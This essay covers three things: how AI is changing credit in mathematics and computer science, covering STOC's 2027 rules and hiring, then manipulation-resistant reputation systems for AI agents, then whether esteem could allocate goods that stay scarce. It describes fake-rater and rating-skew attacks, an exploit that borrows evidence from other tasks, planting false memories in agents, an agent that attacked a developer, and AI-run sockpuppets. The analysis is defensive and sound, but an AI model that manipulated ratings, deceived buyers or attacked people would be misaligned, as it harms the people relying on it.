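In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits that he fears for his job but argues that mathematicians should keep that fear separate from the purpose of research. He sees that purpose as enlarging public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. He would protect people's ability to explore mathematics, but would not leave problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. His account of what mathematics is for is persuasive, but universities still have to choose whom to hire.

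### STOC's experiment

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and an accepted paper there helps a career considerably. Its programme committee worried in *Explaining the New Policies* that people can now make progress on important open problems without understanding them, and might give talks but be unable to answer basic questions. The committee also feared having too much to read. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, has 1,665.

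For 2027, STOC requires every listed author to be human and limits each person to five submissions. It publishes the submissions with the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use, and they must send a video of one of them explaining the paper.

The limit of five papers per person doesn't prevent a large increase in submissions from people who send one each. Submissions to STOC doubled despite the limit, while SODA and ITCS, two other theory conferences, had seen increases of 50 and 66 percent. The limit may still have helped, because STOC's deadline came later in a year of rapid progress, and nobody knows how many papers it would have received without the limit. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) points out that under the limit, a professor who has written one paper with each of eight students can submit only five of those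 papers.

If authors' names are public, someone is answerable for each paper and anyone can count a person's submissions, but the names don't show what each author did. Public names also end the anonymous reviewing that STOC adopted in 2023, so a famous name can again influence reviewers.

The video requirement is the most promising rule because it tests the person as well as the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. At 25 minutes each, the 1,665 videos would run for about 694 hours. If each video had one viewer, each of the committee's 99 members would have to watch about seven hours.

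The requirement also adds work for each paper. Someone with five papers has to prepare five talks, which is a small job for an author who understands them and a much larger one for an author who doesn't. But a determined person could learn to explain a proof that an AI found, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. The video also tests only the author who presents it. Fortnow, who wrote the post on the new rules, thought faking the video itself would be prohibitively expensive for now, and worried that judging papers by their videos would hurt people who aren't native speakers of English.

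Disclosure is the weakest of the rules. Gasarch, the blog's other writer, understands that STOC will not hold AI use against a paper, so authors have no reason to lie. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026) he asks what reviewers are then supposed to do with the information. Fortnow expects that once committees judge people by their disclosures, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Authors are therefore most likely to be honest when disclosure has no consequences. In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), Kretschmer still sees an urgent need for journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures. These would at least give historians and honest colleagues a record of how people found a proof. Authors who now exaggerate their contribution by staying silent would also have to lie in writing, which is easier to punish.

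STOC will notify authors on 1 February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rules improved the selection. FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is asking its community about possible changes of its own through Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey*, which is open until 4 January.

### Hiring people who understand their theorems

Universities face the same problem with more at stake, because a post can last for decades. Fortnow discusses a statement in which a group of theory faculty recommend that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends testing more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example in a chalk talk, where a candidate explains research at a blackboard and answers questions.

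Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders already judge people on a few papers, as do many European hiring committees. If a committee considers only three papers, an applicant gains nothing from a fourth, which removes the reason to mass-produce them. But the limit doesn't show who did the work in those three, and somebody still has to read them. When Fortnow was a department chair, he asked each candidate for a single paper and wasn't sure that someone always read it.

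The July 2026 cut-off uses a paper's date as a rough guide to how much of the work a human did. This is sensible, because older theorems are better evidence of human work, but it favours people who had time to publish before then. Someone who started a doctorate in 2025 may have only three papers, all from the later period that committees distrust.

The chalk talk could restore much of the lost evidence. In the example above, 18 of the 66 applicants with a good theorem are strong. If 16 of those 18 answer questions well, and only 8 of the other 48 do, then two-thirds of the applicants with both a theorem and good answers are strong. These numbers are also invented, but the result depends mainly on how many weak applicants can bluff through an hour of questions from experts.

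Fortnow's experience shows how much a conversation can reveal. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser, Michael Sipser, stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. A committee could use such questions to expose someone who had merely followed an argument, but it could also turn away a young researcher who would understand it in time. Such questions also cannot show who found a proof, since a person can understand someone else's theorem very well.

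Etingof and Gerovitch expect the "ownership culture" of priority and publication records to decline. They would hire on the strength of talks, discussion and oral examination, and papers would no longer be decisive. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would keep judging papers but give no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The choice of problem or a key observation might still earn credit. This is a reasonable way to measure what a person added to mathematics but a poor way to measure ability, because a student who proves a difficult lemma alone has shown skill even if AI could also prove it. The standard would also change with every new model, so work that earned credit in March might earn none by November.

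Applicants need to know soon which of these standards a department will use. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student, asks committees to state in this year's job listings which activities they will reward. Otherwise students have to guess whether to spend the year generating papers or learning to explain them.

A department with 300 applicants may have time to question only ten of them thoroughly. It has to choose those ten based on their papers and recommendation letters, and Fortnow notes that many of the letters now seem to be AI-written as well. He suggests that an AI could read every application closely and interview candidates about their research, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it. An applicant who takes the interview at home could have a second AI supply the answers.

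## Ratings of AI agents and designs that resist fake accounts

Someone choosing an AI agent to book freight or compare insurance usually has only a listing and a score to go on, and so does an agent hiring another agent. ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read and no single company controls. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and reached two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, a few days later.

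### How ERC-8004 works

An agent's owner creates an entry in the identity registry, with a link to a file that describes the agent and its services. Any account can then add a rating to the reputation registry. A rating consists of a number, up to two labels such as "trust" or "uptime", and an optional link to evidence. The software rejects ratings from the owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to run the agent. It has no other rule about who may rate, and this one applies to accounts, so an owner can rate the agent from a second account.

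Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, released in June. They found about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BSC and 15 percent on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

### Following the money to the false raters

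Every blockchain account needs currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it the first coins. The team looked up who had first funded each rater, then who had first funded that account, and so on. When several raters' trails led back to the same account, the team grouped them and flagged them as probable false raters.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
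| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The method can flag innocent people, because customers who withdraw currency from the same exchange may share a first funder and have nothing else in common. The team excluded automated contracts as funders, but apparently not exchanges. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest groups. On BSC, one funder financed 20 raters who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. The team also traced 80 raters on Base to a single operator. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 were never active again.

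The clearest sign of deliberate inflation comes from Ethereum. Among its rated agents, 253 had a valid description and listed a service, which is the closest the data comes to identifying working agents. Flagged raters had rated 205 of them, or 81 percent. Of those 205 agents, 61 had only flagged ratings. The other 144 had both flagged and unflagged ratings, and removing the flagged ones lowered their scores by a median of 15.9 points, for example from 90 to about 74. Flagged raters had rated only 38 percent of the rated agents that listed no service, so they seem to have concentrated on agents that customers might choose.

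The other two blockchains don't fit that explanation. On Base, flagged raters had rated 94 percent of the agents that listed a service and 98.5 percent of those with no description. Removing their ratings left the median score in mixed cases almost unchanged. On BSC, removing the flagged ratings raised the scores of the 23 mixed cases with a service by a median of 7.1 points. Somebody was probably running scripts over the whole list of agents. They may have hoped for a later reward, as tea's spammers did, but the study does not establish a motive.

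### A quarter of a cent

ERC-8004 leaves readers to choose which ratings to average, and its specification warns that an average of everyone's ratings is easy to abuse. The designers expect other services to assess the raters, but no such services existed at the time of the study.

The simplest attack exploits the fact that a rating can be almost any number, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one further rating of

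(n + 1) × t − n × m

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. The open scale also causes confusion without any attack, because some raters use the number to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop an attacker from skewing an average with one out-of-range vote. To raise an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target of t, the attacker would need n × (t − m) ÷ (100 − t) perfect ratings. Raising an agent with ten ratings from 80 to 90 would therefore take ten more. But most agents have only a few ratings, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needed one perfect rating to reach 90. One rating costs about 5.5 cents in fees on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base.

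The rewards were small too. Among the agents on Base whose payments the team could trace, the median had received 70 cents. That is still 259 times the cost of the rating, so by the inequality for when faking pays, it would pay even in this market if a better score brings in customers. The study did not test whether better scores do that.

Requiring evidence would help only if somebody checked it. At least 98.7 percent of the ratings on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, 770 ratings included a claimed proof of payment, but flagged raters wrote 92.6 percent of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The team recommends that the registry verify payments itself, use medians, limit each rater's influence and group raters by who funded them.

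### Why free accounts defeat simple scores

Researchers had worked out much of this problem before there were AI agents to rate. In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied what happens when anyone can take a new name for free, and concluded that people then have to distrust newcomers. Suppose a seller can gain $10 by cheating a customer and then return under a new name. If customers treat new sellers like established ones, the seller can profit this way repeatedly. If new sellers must accept $2 less on each of their first five sales, returning costs the $10 gained by cheating, but honest newcomers lose $10 too.

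Reddit's minimum karma rules are dues of this kind. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, notes that Friedman and Resnick also described a way to avoid dues by giving people free names that they cannot replace. Cheats could not then start again under new names, so there would be no need to impose dues on honest newcomers.

Somebody has to make sure that each person gets only one such name. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can't rule out false ones, except under unrealistic assumptions about its members' resources and coordination. If a site made each account solve a puzzle that takes a computer an hour, for example, someone with ten computers could still open ten accounts. Someone with one computer could do the same in ten hours, unless the site tested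 every account at the same time. China's social credit schemes avoid the problem because the state issues the identity numbers.

A network without such an authority can still limit what false accounts achieve, depending on how it computes the score. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful score can resist false identities if it treats all accounts alike, meaning that swapping the accounts' names would make no difference. This is because an attacker can copy every account and link in the network and own all the copied accounts. A rule that ignores names gives each copy the same score as its original, so the attacker's copy of the most respected member scores as highly as the real one.

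Cheng and Friedman also showed that some scores resist false identities if they are calculated from a particular member's point of view. The copied network is then easy to ignore, because the viewer has no links to anyone in it. Whuffie worked this way, since it depended on whom the viewer respected. Ordinary PageRank, which tea built on, treats all packages alike. Starting it from a list of trusted projects removes that weakness.

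### A thousand accounts behind one link

A trust graph is a network whose links record who vouches for, rates or pays whom. Vouch, a tool some open-source projects use to admit contributors, relies on a simple one. Links can also have strengths. A maximum-flow rule treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the link's strength, and an account's score is the most that can flow to it from the viewer without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

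Suppose Maria trusts several colleagues with a strength of 5 each. One of them, Ben, carelessly gives a strength of 1 to a stranger, who runs a thousand fake accounts that endorse one another with a strength of 100. Any trust that flows from Maria to those accounts must pass through Ben's link to the stranger, so the stranger's main account can receive at most 1.

| Account | Endorsements | Score if the rule counts endorsers | Score by maximum flow from Maria |
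|---|---|---|---|
| Honest newcomer | Three of Maria's colleagues, strength 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Stranger's main account | 999 false accounts, strength 100 each, behind Ben's link of 1 | 999 | 1 |

A system that pays people according to their scores has to compute the flow to all the accounts at once, so that the thousand accounts share a total score of 1. If it computes each score separately, each of the thousand can have a score of 1, and together they collect a thousand payments.

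The stranger gains from more people like Ben, but not from more false accounts. The attacker therefore has a reason to switch from inventing people to persuading real ones, which language models have made easier. Prost points out that defences of this type assume false accounts have few links to honest ones, and that attacks at the edges of a network can defeat these defences.

### Anduin: scores from payments

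In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (November 2026) applied the idea to records of what AI agents had bought. The lead author did the work at the payments company Circle. The data covers 66 million automatic payments, worth $6.1 million in total, on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

Suppose a buyer has paid a weather service $4 and is looking for a map service. Anduin finds other customers of the weather service and the map services they have paid. It treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid. The pipes run from the buyer to the weather service, on to its other customers, and from them to each map service.

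An attacker who owns a worthless map service can open a thousand accounts and have each pay it $1,000 at almost no cost, because the attacker keeps the money. But these payments affect the buyer's rankings only if the accounts also pay the weather service, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If each account pays the weather service a tenth of a cent, the map service scores at most $1, the total the weather service received from them. A single account could get the same score by paying the weather service $1, without the other 999 accounts' transaction fees. Ramji's team proves that this limit holds however many accounts the attacker creates, assuming the attacker does not own any service the buyer already uses.

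To test Anduin, the team took 90 days of payments and found 813 buyers who paid an established service for the first time in the following month. For each rule, the team measured how often it had ranked that service first and how much an attacker would have had to spend to be ranked first for all 813 buyers.

| Rule | Ranked the buyer's next service first | Cost of first place for all 813 | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
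|---|---|---|---|
| Count payments to the service | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Count its customers who share a service with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Strict maximum flow predicts badly because no service can score more than the buyer has spent in total, and many services tie at that limit. Anduin's best version breaks many of the ties by raising the capacity of the buyer's links when several customers recommend the same service. The capacity of the attacker's links stays equal to what the attacker has paid, so the proof still holds. This version is almost as accurate as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to cheat.

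The $8,259 is about 20 percent of what the 813 buyers had spent. In a market this small, that may not deter a determined company, and an attacker who targets only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, can reach first place for $291. The 813 are also a small and unusual group among the 136,646 buyers in those 90 days, few of whom paid anyone in the following month. The test measures whether Anduin predicts what buyers will choose, which is weak evidence of whether they chose well.

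Anduin does nothing for a buyer with no payment history, and it can't rank a new service until a connected customer has paid for it. It also offers little protection against Doctorow's patient swindler, who delivers honest work until the big orders arrive. The payments from the swindler's satisfied customers are genuine, and the proof does not limit the score they produce.

### MagMell: the lowest of several signals

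Anduin is expensive to cheat because its links are payments. Scientists don't pay to endorse a paper, so Prost's MagMell publishing network relies on several signals that are hard to fake together. The idea comes from HIV treatment, where doctors combine drugs because a virus that mutates to resist one is still vulnerable to the others. MagMell computes ten signals about each author and uses the lowest rather than the average.

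Suppose an author scores 60 each for citations, the share of them that come from other fields, and the trustworthiness of the people citing. Joining a citation ring raises the first score to 100 and cuts the second to 40. A rating based on the average would rise from 60 to 67, but one based on the lowest score would fall to 40.

MagMell applies this rule strictly to only a few measures of merit. Signals of misconduct count against an author mainly when the author ranks in roughly the lowest 2 percent of comparable accounts. An early version ranked every author on every measure, and the resulting order of honest authors mostly reflected noise.

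One signal compares how long a reviewer had a paper open with how long it takes to read. At 238 words a minute, a typical reading speed, a 7,000-word paper takes about half an hour, so a review that arrives five minutes after the reviewer opened the file is suspicious. An AI agent could wait before submitting its review, but each account has a weekly reading allowance of about 200,000 words, enough for 28 papers of that length. An attacker who wants to review more needs more accounts.

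Extra accounts are hard to create because a newcomer normally needs an existing member or an institution to vouch for them. Members can vouch for five people a year and stake some of their own reputation on each. If the newcomer turns out to be a false account within a year, the member loses the stake.

Reviewers also stake reputation on their verdicts, and a year or two later the system settles the stakes according to how independent readers received the paper. Under the suggested settings, ignoring a smaller bonus, a reviewer who stakes 10 points gains 3 for being completely right, loses 3 for wrong praise, and loses 4.5 for wrong criticism. If those were the only outcomes, a reviewer would expect to gain points by praising a paper when more than 50 percent sure, and by criticising it only when more than 60 percent sure.

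Prost proves a limit on the gains from cheating in a simplified model where each trick has a fixed effect on each signal. If no combination of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, an attacker can gain at most the gap between their strongest and weakest honest signals. Someone with honest scores of 70, 60 and 30 could gain no more than 40. Prost does not claim that MagMell meets the condition, which depends on how well real tricks work. For floods of AI-written papers, the main unknown is how often a generated paper earns recognition. Rachel So's modest record suggests this is rare, but her papers stated that an AI had written them.

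Nobody has built MagMell, so the results come from simulations with invented data. In these, networks of false accounts, citation rings and floods of generated papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. This protection also made honest authors' ranks match the quality of their work less closely. The system rarely settled criticisms, because few people read a paper that others have criticised, which left too little evidence to determine who was right.

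The system needs little storage or computing. Prost estimates that the shared record would grow by about 26 kilobytes per person per year, and recomputing the scores of 100,000 people took between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds. The drawbacks for users are more serious. What each person reads is public, and reviewers have to sign their reviews until somebody designs a suitable way to hide their names. A good researcher in a tiny field may also rank low because few outsiders cite the work.

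### Real people who praise each other's work

All of these designs make it hard to pretend to be many people. *Wash-building in contribution protocols is not a Sybil problem*, a forum post about funding for open-source software, deals with groups of real people who build on and endorse one another's worthless work. It argues that no analysis of these links alone can tell such a group from honest collaborators, because the group can copy any pattern that honest people produce. In the author's own test, the measured difference between a well-built fake network and a genuine one was zero. A model that tried to predict a human jury's choices from the links was right about 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

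Maximum flow does not depend on telling the two apart, but it protects less here than against false accounts. The thousand accounts behind Ben's link could receive a total flow of only 1, but real people have colleagues and old friends who trust them. If 200 members of a praise circle each have three genuine links of strength 1 from outside it, up to 600 can flow into the circle, and the members can direct all of it to one person.

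The post proposes relying on evidence from outside the group, such as independent people using the work. Contributors would put up a bond, in work rather than money, and get it back when outsiders used what they had made. Groups that worked closely together would put up more. Nobody would have to decide who is cheating, but contributors whose honest work took years to find users would have to wait that long to get their bonds back. The proposal also needs a measure of outside use that people can't buy. The post admits it has none, and citations from strangers would not qualify because they are for sale.

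### Proof of personhood and rented accounts

Proof of personhood would give each person a name they cannot replace with a new one, as Friedman and Resnick wanted. World ID, which Reddit accepts, gives people a credential after a device scans their irises. Personhood credentials are a more general proposal, in which a trusted issuer gives each person one digital credential and a website learns only that its holder is a person who has not already registered there. "Pseudonym parties" need no scanner. People gather in person to collect tokens, and each person can get only one because the gatherings are all held at the same time.

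A check of this kind would stop one person from running a thousand accounts. On Moltbook, where the average owner had 88 agents, it could have limited each owner to a single vote. But a website's operators cannot tell from the check who is currently using the credential. People who have no interest in a site can rent out their accounts there, much as sellers already offer aged Reddit accounts, and the renter can let an AI agent do the posting.

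The invented illustrator needs 50 accounts to fake reviews with AI, and the scheme loses money if each account costs more than $27.60. If people rent out their verified accounts for $20 each, the scheme costs $1,620 and brings in $2,000. At $30 each, it costs $2,120, which is more than it brings in.

The rent for a credential would depend largely on what its owner has to lose. Owners would ask for much more if a site could ban them for life, because they could not get a second credential. But a lifetime ban would also fall on people whose phone was stolen or whom the site wrongly accused. A site could allow appeals, but owners who had rented out their credentials could appeal too.

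Verified raters can also be wrong, lazy or friends of the seller. Similarly, Ramji and colleagues point out that checks on service sellers confirm the sellers' identity but not the quality of their service. They add that standards designed for humans suit software agents poorly.

### Good at one task, trusted with another

An agent with a real identity and record can still mislead customers about what it is good at. A service that assigns tasks to agents may have little evidence about how well each one handles a particular kind of task, so it uses evidence from similar tasks. Xia and Wang (2026) show in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* how an attacker can exploit this practice.

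In a simple version of their formula, an agent's score for payments is a weighted average of its results on payments, which count fully, and its results on a related skill such as managing calendars, which count a tenth as much. Suppose an agent has completed one calendar task perfectly and has never handled a payment. Its payment score is (0.1 × 1) ÷ 0.1, which is a perfect 1, because the low weight cancels out when nothing else is in the average. An honest specialist with a 90 percent success rate on payments ranks below it.

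In one of Xia and Wang's tests, a single faked result was enough to capture the assignments. The gap in competence between the chosen agents and the best available rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no payment record helps, but the attacker can get around this by failing one payment task and completing 100 calendar tasks. Its score is then (0 + 10) ÷ (1 + 10), or 91 percent, still just ahead of the specialist. The attacker earns standing where it is easy to get and uses it where it is valuable, which is a small example of the danger of convertibility.

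### Agents with swappable parts

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot discipline AI agents. They say it works on people because a person stays roughly the same, remembers a punishment, suffers from it and can't easily become somebody else. An agent is made up of parts, including a language model, instructions, tools and stored memories, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the name that carries the rating.

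An operator could earn a high rating with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one, or delete a badly rated agent and start an identical copy under a new name. Outsiders can also manipulate an agent while it keeps its good rating. In one experiment that Hu's team cites, attackers planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries, with a 98.2 percent success rate.

A rating can still discipline the agent's operator, who remembers a bad rating and loses money from it. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek accept this for today's services with identifiable operators, but they expect it to fail as agents hire other agents through long chains and as some agents keep running without an owner. The matplotlib case supports their worry, since the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh remains anonymous.

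Their argument is strong against punishing an agent but weaker against using ratings to choose one. A restaurant's reviews remain useful after it changes chefs, because the owner still wants customers and picked the new chef with that in mind. An agent's rating can work the same way if a known company operates it and would lose business when quality drops. Ratings of agents with anonymous operators deserve much less trust, and ERC-8004 accepts both kinds of agent.

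Hu's team would rather restrict and monitor agents while they work than rate them afterwards. They propose, among other things, tying an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact parts, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. This would stop an operator from quietly switching to a cheaper model. But an agent that was updated every month would lose its record each time, and by Friedman and Resnick's reasoning customers would then have to treat it as a newcomer. Some developers would probably put off security fixes to keep their ratings.

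## Whether esteem can allocate what stays scarce in a post-scarcity society

A rating helps a customer choose between AI agents, but the customer still pays for the work. In Doctorow's Bitchun Society nobody pays, and esteem alone decides who gets the things that are still scarce. How well that could work depends partly on which things are scarce.

### What would stay scarce

The economist Fred Hirsch gave the best-known account of what stays scarce in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He distinguished a material economy, in which better technology keeps raising output, from a positional economy, in which it can't. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs Hirsch's positional goods as scarce goods whose supply nobody can increase much without making them worse. Unlike fridges, Old Master paintings can't be made in greater numbers, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once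 enough people find it. Hirsch's examples also include leadership jobs, status symbols and suburban land.

People don't have to be vain to compete for these goods. Access to the sea is pleasant whatever the neighbours have, and Tyssedal points out that limited supply is enough to make people compete. Rank is scarce in a stricter sense, because its point is to be ahead of others. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy them both.

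In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world in which people have developed superintelligent AI safely, govern it well, and no longer need human labour. Even then, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, land would be limited, and people would probably still enjoy outdoing one another, for example by getting tickets to the most popular events.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom gives such limits too little weight. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he singles out positional goods and control over other people. He also doubts that material plenty would last, because once an AI system copies itself faster than its copies disappear, its descendants will multiply until they compete for land and energy. Both are finite even for a civilisation that spreads at nearly the speed of light. This is speculative, since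 people or other AI systems might prevent the copying. If he is right, a post-scarcity society would gradually have to ration more.

Attention is a mixed case. An AI doctor could see every patient at once, so diagnosis might stop being scarce, but a particular human doctor would still have only 24 hours in a day. Some people will still want the human doctor. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes a coffee business that is hiring more baristas per store and rolling back automation.

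### What people would admire

Raymond's gift economy depends on gifts that somebody needs, but it is unclear what anyone could give in Bostrom's utopia. In a review of Bostrom's book, Hammerton (2024) explains that AI could do almost anything better than its owner, and that even exercise and study would become unnecessary if tiny robots trained people's muscles and software edited skills into their brains.

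Bostrom suggests that people could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club. They could then admire each other's play. This is plausible, because interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. People could also keep admiring kindness and good company.

A golfer's score impresses people only if the golfer hit the ball. Today an open-source maintainer can test a stranger's code and merge it without caring much who wrote it. If AI can write better code than any human, usefulness no longer distinguishes one contributor from another, and esteem has to rest on the claim that a person did the work unaided. Testing the code can't confirm that claim, just as checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who found it.

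### Why nobody can buy esteem

In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit call esteem an untradable commodity, for reasons they had given in an earlier paper, *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (Brennan and Pettit, 2000). To esteem someone is to judge them favourably, and people can't choose their judgements. If a rich man offers me money to admire him, I can say that I do, but I can't decide to admire him. I also can't transfer other people's admiration for me to him.

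Openly seeking esteem can also forfeit it. Someone who gives to charity only in front of an audience provides no evidence of generosity at other times. Brennan and Pettit quote the social theorist Jon Elster's axiom that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress", but they think it goes too far. A pianist who is obviously showing off may seem immodest but is still a good pianist, and most people would consider it shameless to care nothing for anyone's opinion. The loss of esteem therefore falls mainly on people who want to be admired for their character.

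There are good arguments for allocating what stays scarce by esteem. Money can't buy esteem directly, and esteem encourages good behaviour at almost no expense. Neighbours think less of people who drop litter, for example, without anyone having to pay an inspector. A society without wages would need a reason like this for people to do unpleasant work.

Esteem exists in people's minds, so whoever hands out the scarce goods has to rely on outward signs of it. Brennan and Pettit list three services that can stand in for esteem: paying attention to someone, speaking well of them and associating with them. People can give or trade all three. A reputation score counts such services, so it can be bought even though esteem can't. In 2000 Brennan and Pettit found it implausible that researchers commonly made cynical offers to cite and praise one another, but the trade in citations has since made that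 judgement out of date.

### Being found out by accident

Brennan and Pettit also worked out how much publicity suits someone who wants esteem, in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004). They let P be the chance that others see a good deed, and assume that everyone knows P. If others do see it, they give esteem A when the chance was close to zero and a smaller amount, B, when an audience was certain. In between, esteem falls in a straight line, so the expected amount is

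P × (A − (A − B) × P)

If A is 10 and B is 2, a person who is certain to have an audience gets 2 units of esteem. Expected esteem is highest, at about 3.1, when P, the probability of being noticed, is A ÷ [2(A − B)], or 0.625. A modest person who is sometimes noticed can therefore expect more esteem than someone who always performs for an audience.

An AI agent can remove the trade-off by doing what used to require a discreet friend. It can pose as a passer-by who happened to see the good deed, and it can invent the deed as well. Because the audience doesn't know that the supposedly modest person arranged the discovery, it believes discovery was unlikely and gives nearly the full 10.

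### Winning the cabin without the admiration

People want esteem both for itself and for what it brings, and fake admirers can only help with the second. In a hypothetical example, 5,000 people want one of 50 lake cabins, each available for a year at a time, and a committee gives them to the applicants with the highest standing. One applicant, Nadia, has her AI agents run 200 accounts that thank her for favours she never did. She knows the accounts are hers, so their praise can't satisfy a wish to be admired. Brennan and Pettit suggest that favourable opinion is good in itself at least when the person endorses the basis for it, which Nadia can't do here. But the committee doesn't know the accounts are fake, so she gets a cabin.

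Each scarce good that a society distributes by standing gives people another reason to run sockpuppets, whether or not they care what anybody thinks.

Persuasion is harder to classify. If Nadia's agents write moving letters in her name and real neighbours come to like her because of them, the admiration is genuine, although she did nothing to earn it. Some people in her position would feel like frauds, and others would enjoy being admired.

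Brennan and Pettit were fairly optimistic about the internet in 2004. They expected people online to care about the reputation of their pseudonyms, just as Mary Ann Evans had every reason to protect the good name of her pseudonym, George Eliot. They conceded that a new pseudonym has no reputation to lose. Their argument works when there is a person behind each name who wants others to admire it. Voltaire used 176 pseudonyms, but he had to write everything that appeared under them. Nadia may never read what her 200 admirers post, and she can discard any of them without regret.

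### How AI agents could break coordination by esteem

The case against allocating by esteem starts with people's limited time. If each adult in a town of 10,000 adults spends two hours a week reading about what others have done and deciding whom to credit, and each claim takes half an hour, they can check 40,000 claims a week, or four per adult. If each adult's agent submits 100 claims a week, people can check only 4 percent of the million submitted. They could check more by spending more time on it, but that would use up attention, one of the things the system is supposed to ration.

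Persuasion does harm even when people read carefully, as in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. If a town removed every sockpuppet, some residents would still have more persuasive agents than others, and residents' standing would depend partly on how well their agents wrote.

People who already have standing may gain most from cheating. Brennan and Pettit assume that good reputations in different fields reinforce each other, so that a person's total is

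R(X) + R(Y) + c × R(X) × R(Y)

where R(X) and R(Y) are the reputations in two fields and c is a positive constant. With c at 0.5, a gardener with a reputation of 4 who fakes a reputation of 2 for charity work rises from 4 to 10. A stranger with no reputation who fakes the same charity work rises from 0 to 2. The formula is an assumption, not a measurement, but many people do find a good surgeon more impressive for also being a good cellist. It would make worse the concentration of standing that Doctorow complained about.

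Honest people would also have to compete harder for esteem. Hirsch described how, as more people compete for leadership jobs, employers ask for more qualifications and everyone studies longer for the same number of jobs. The same could happen with esteem. If half the applicants for the cabins have agents that publicise their good deeds, the others need agents too, to keep their place. Brennan and Pettit foresaw a race for publicity in which each person does far more and ends up with no more esteem. This can happen without anyone lying, which makes it harder to prevent than fraud.

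### Would fraud lose its motive?

A defender of the Bitchun Society could reply that people mostly cheat for money or a career, like tea's spammers and the researchers who buy citations. With food and housing free, much of that pressure would disappear.

This is partly right, but wealth has not ended competition so far. Bostrom recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted nearly a century ago that rising productivity would leave people with almost no need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps a quarter less, and says that much of the extra wealth was spent on positional goods. Money also isn't the only motive, since people kept sending reports to the curl project, most of them good, after it stopped paying for them.

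Removing money would put sellers of false praise out of business, since customers would have little to pay them with. That would have protected a society that ran on reputation in 2010, when a cheat needed to hire writers, but a cheat with capable AI agents can produce false praise without a seller.

Free basics also weaken the penalty for gaming the system. If everyone is guaranteed a bed, meals and network access, a person with no standing loses almost nothing when caught. A society could take away the basics as punishment, but then it would no longer guarantee them.

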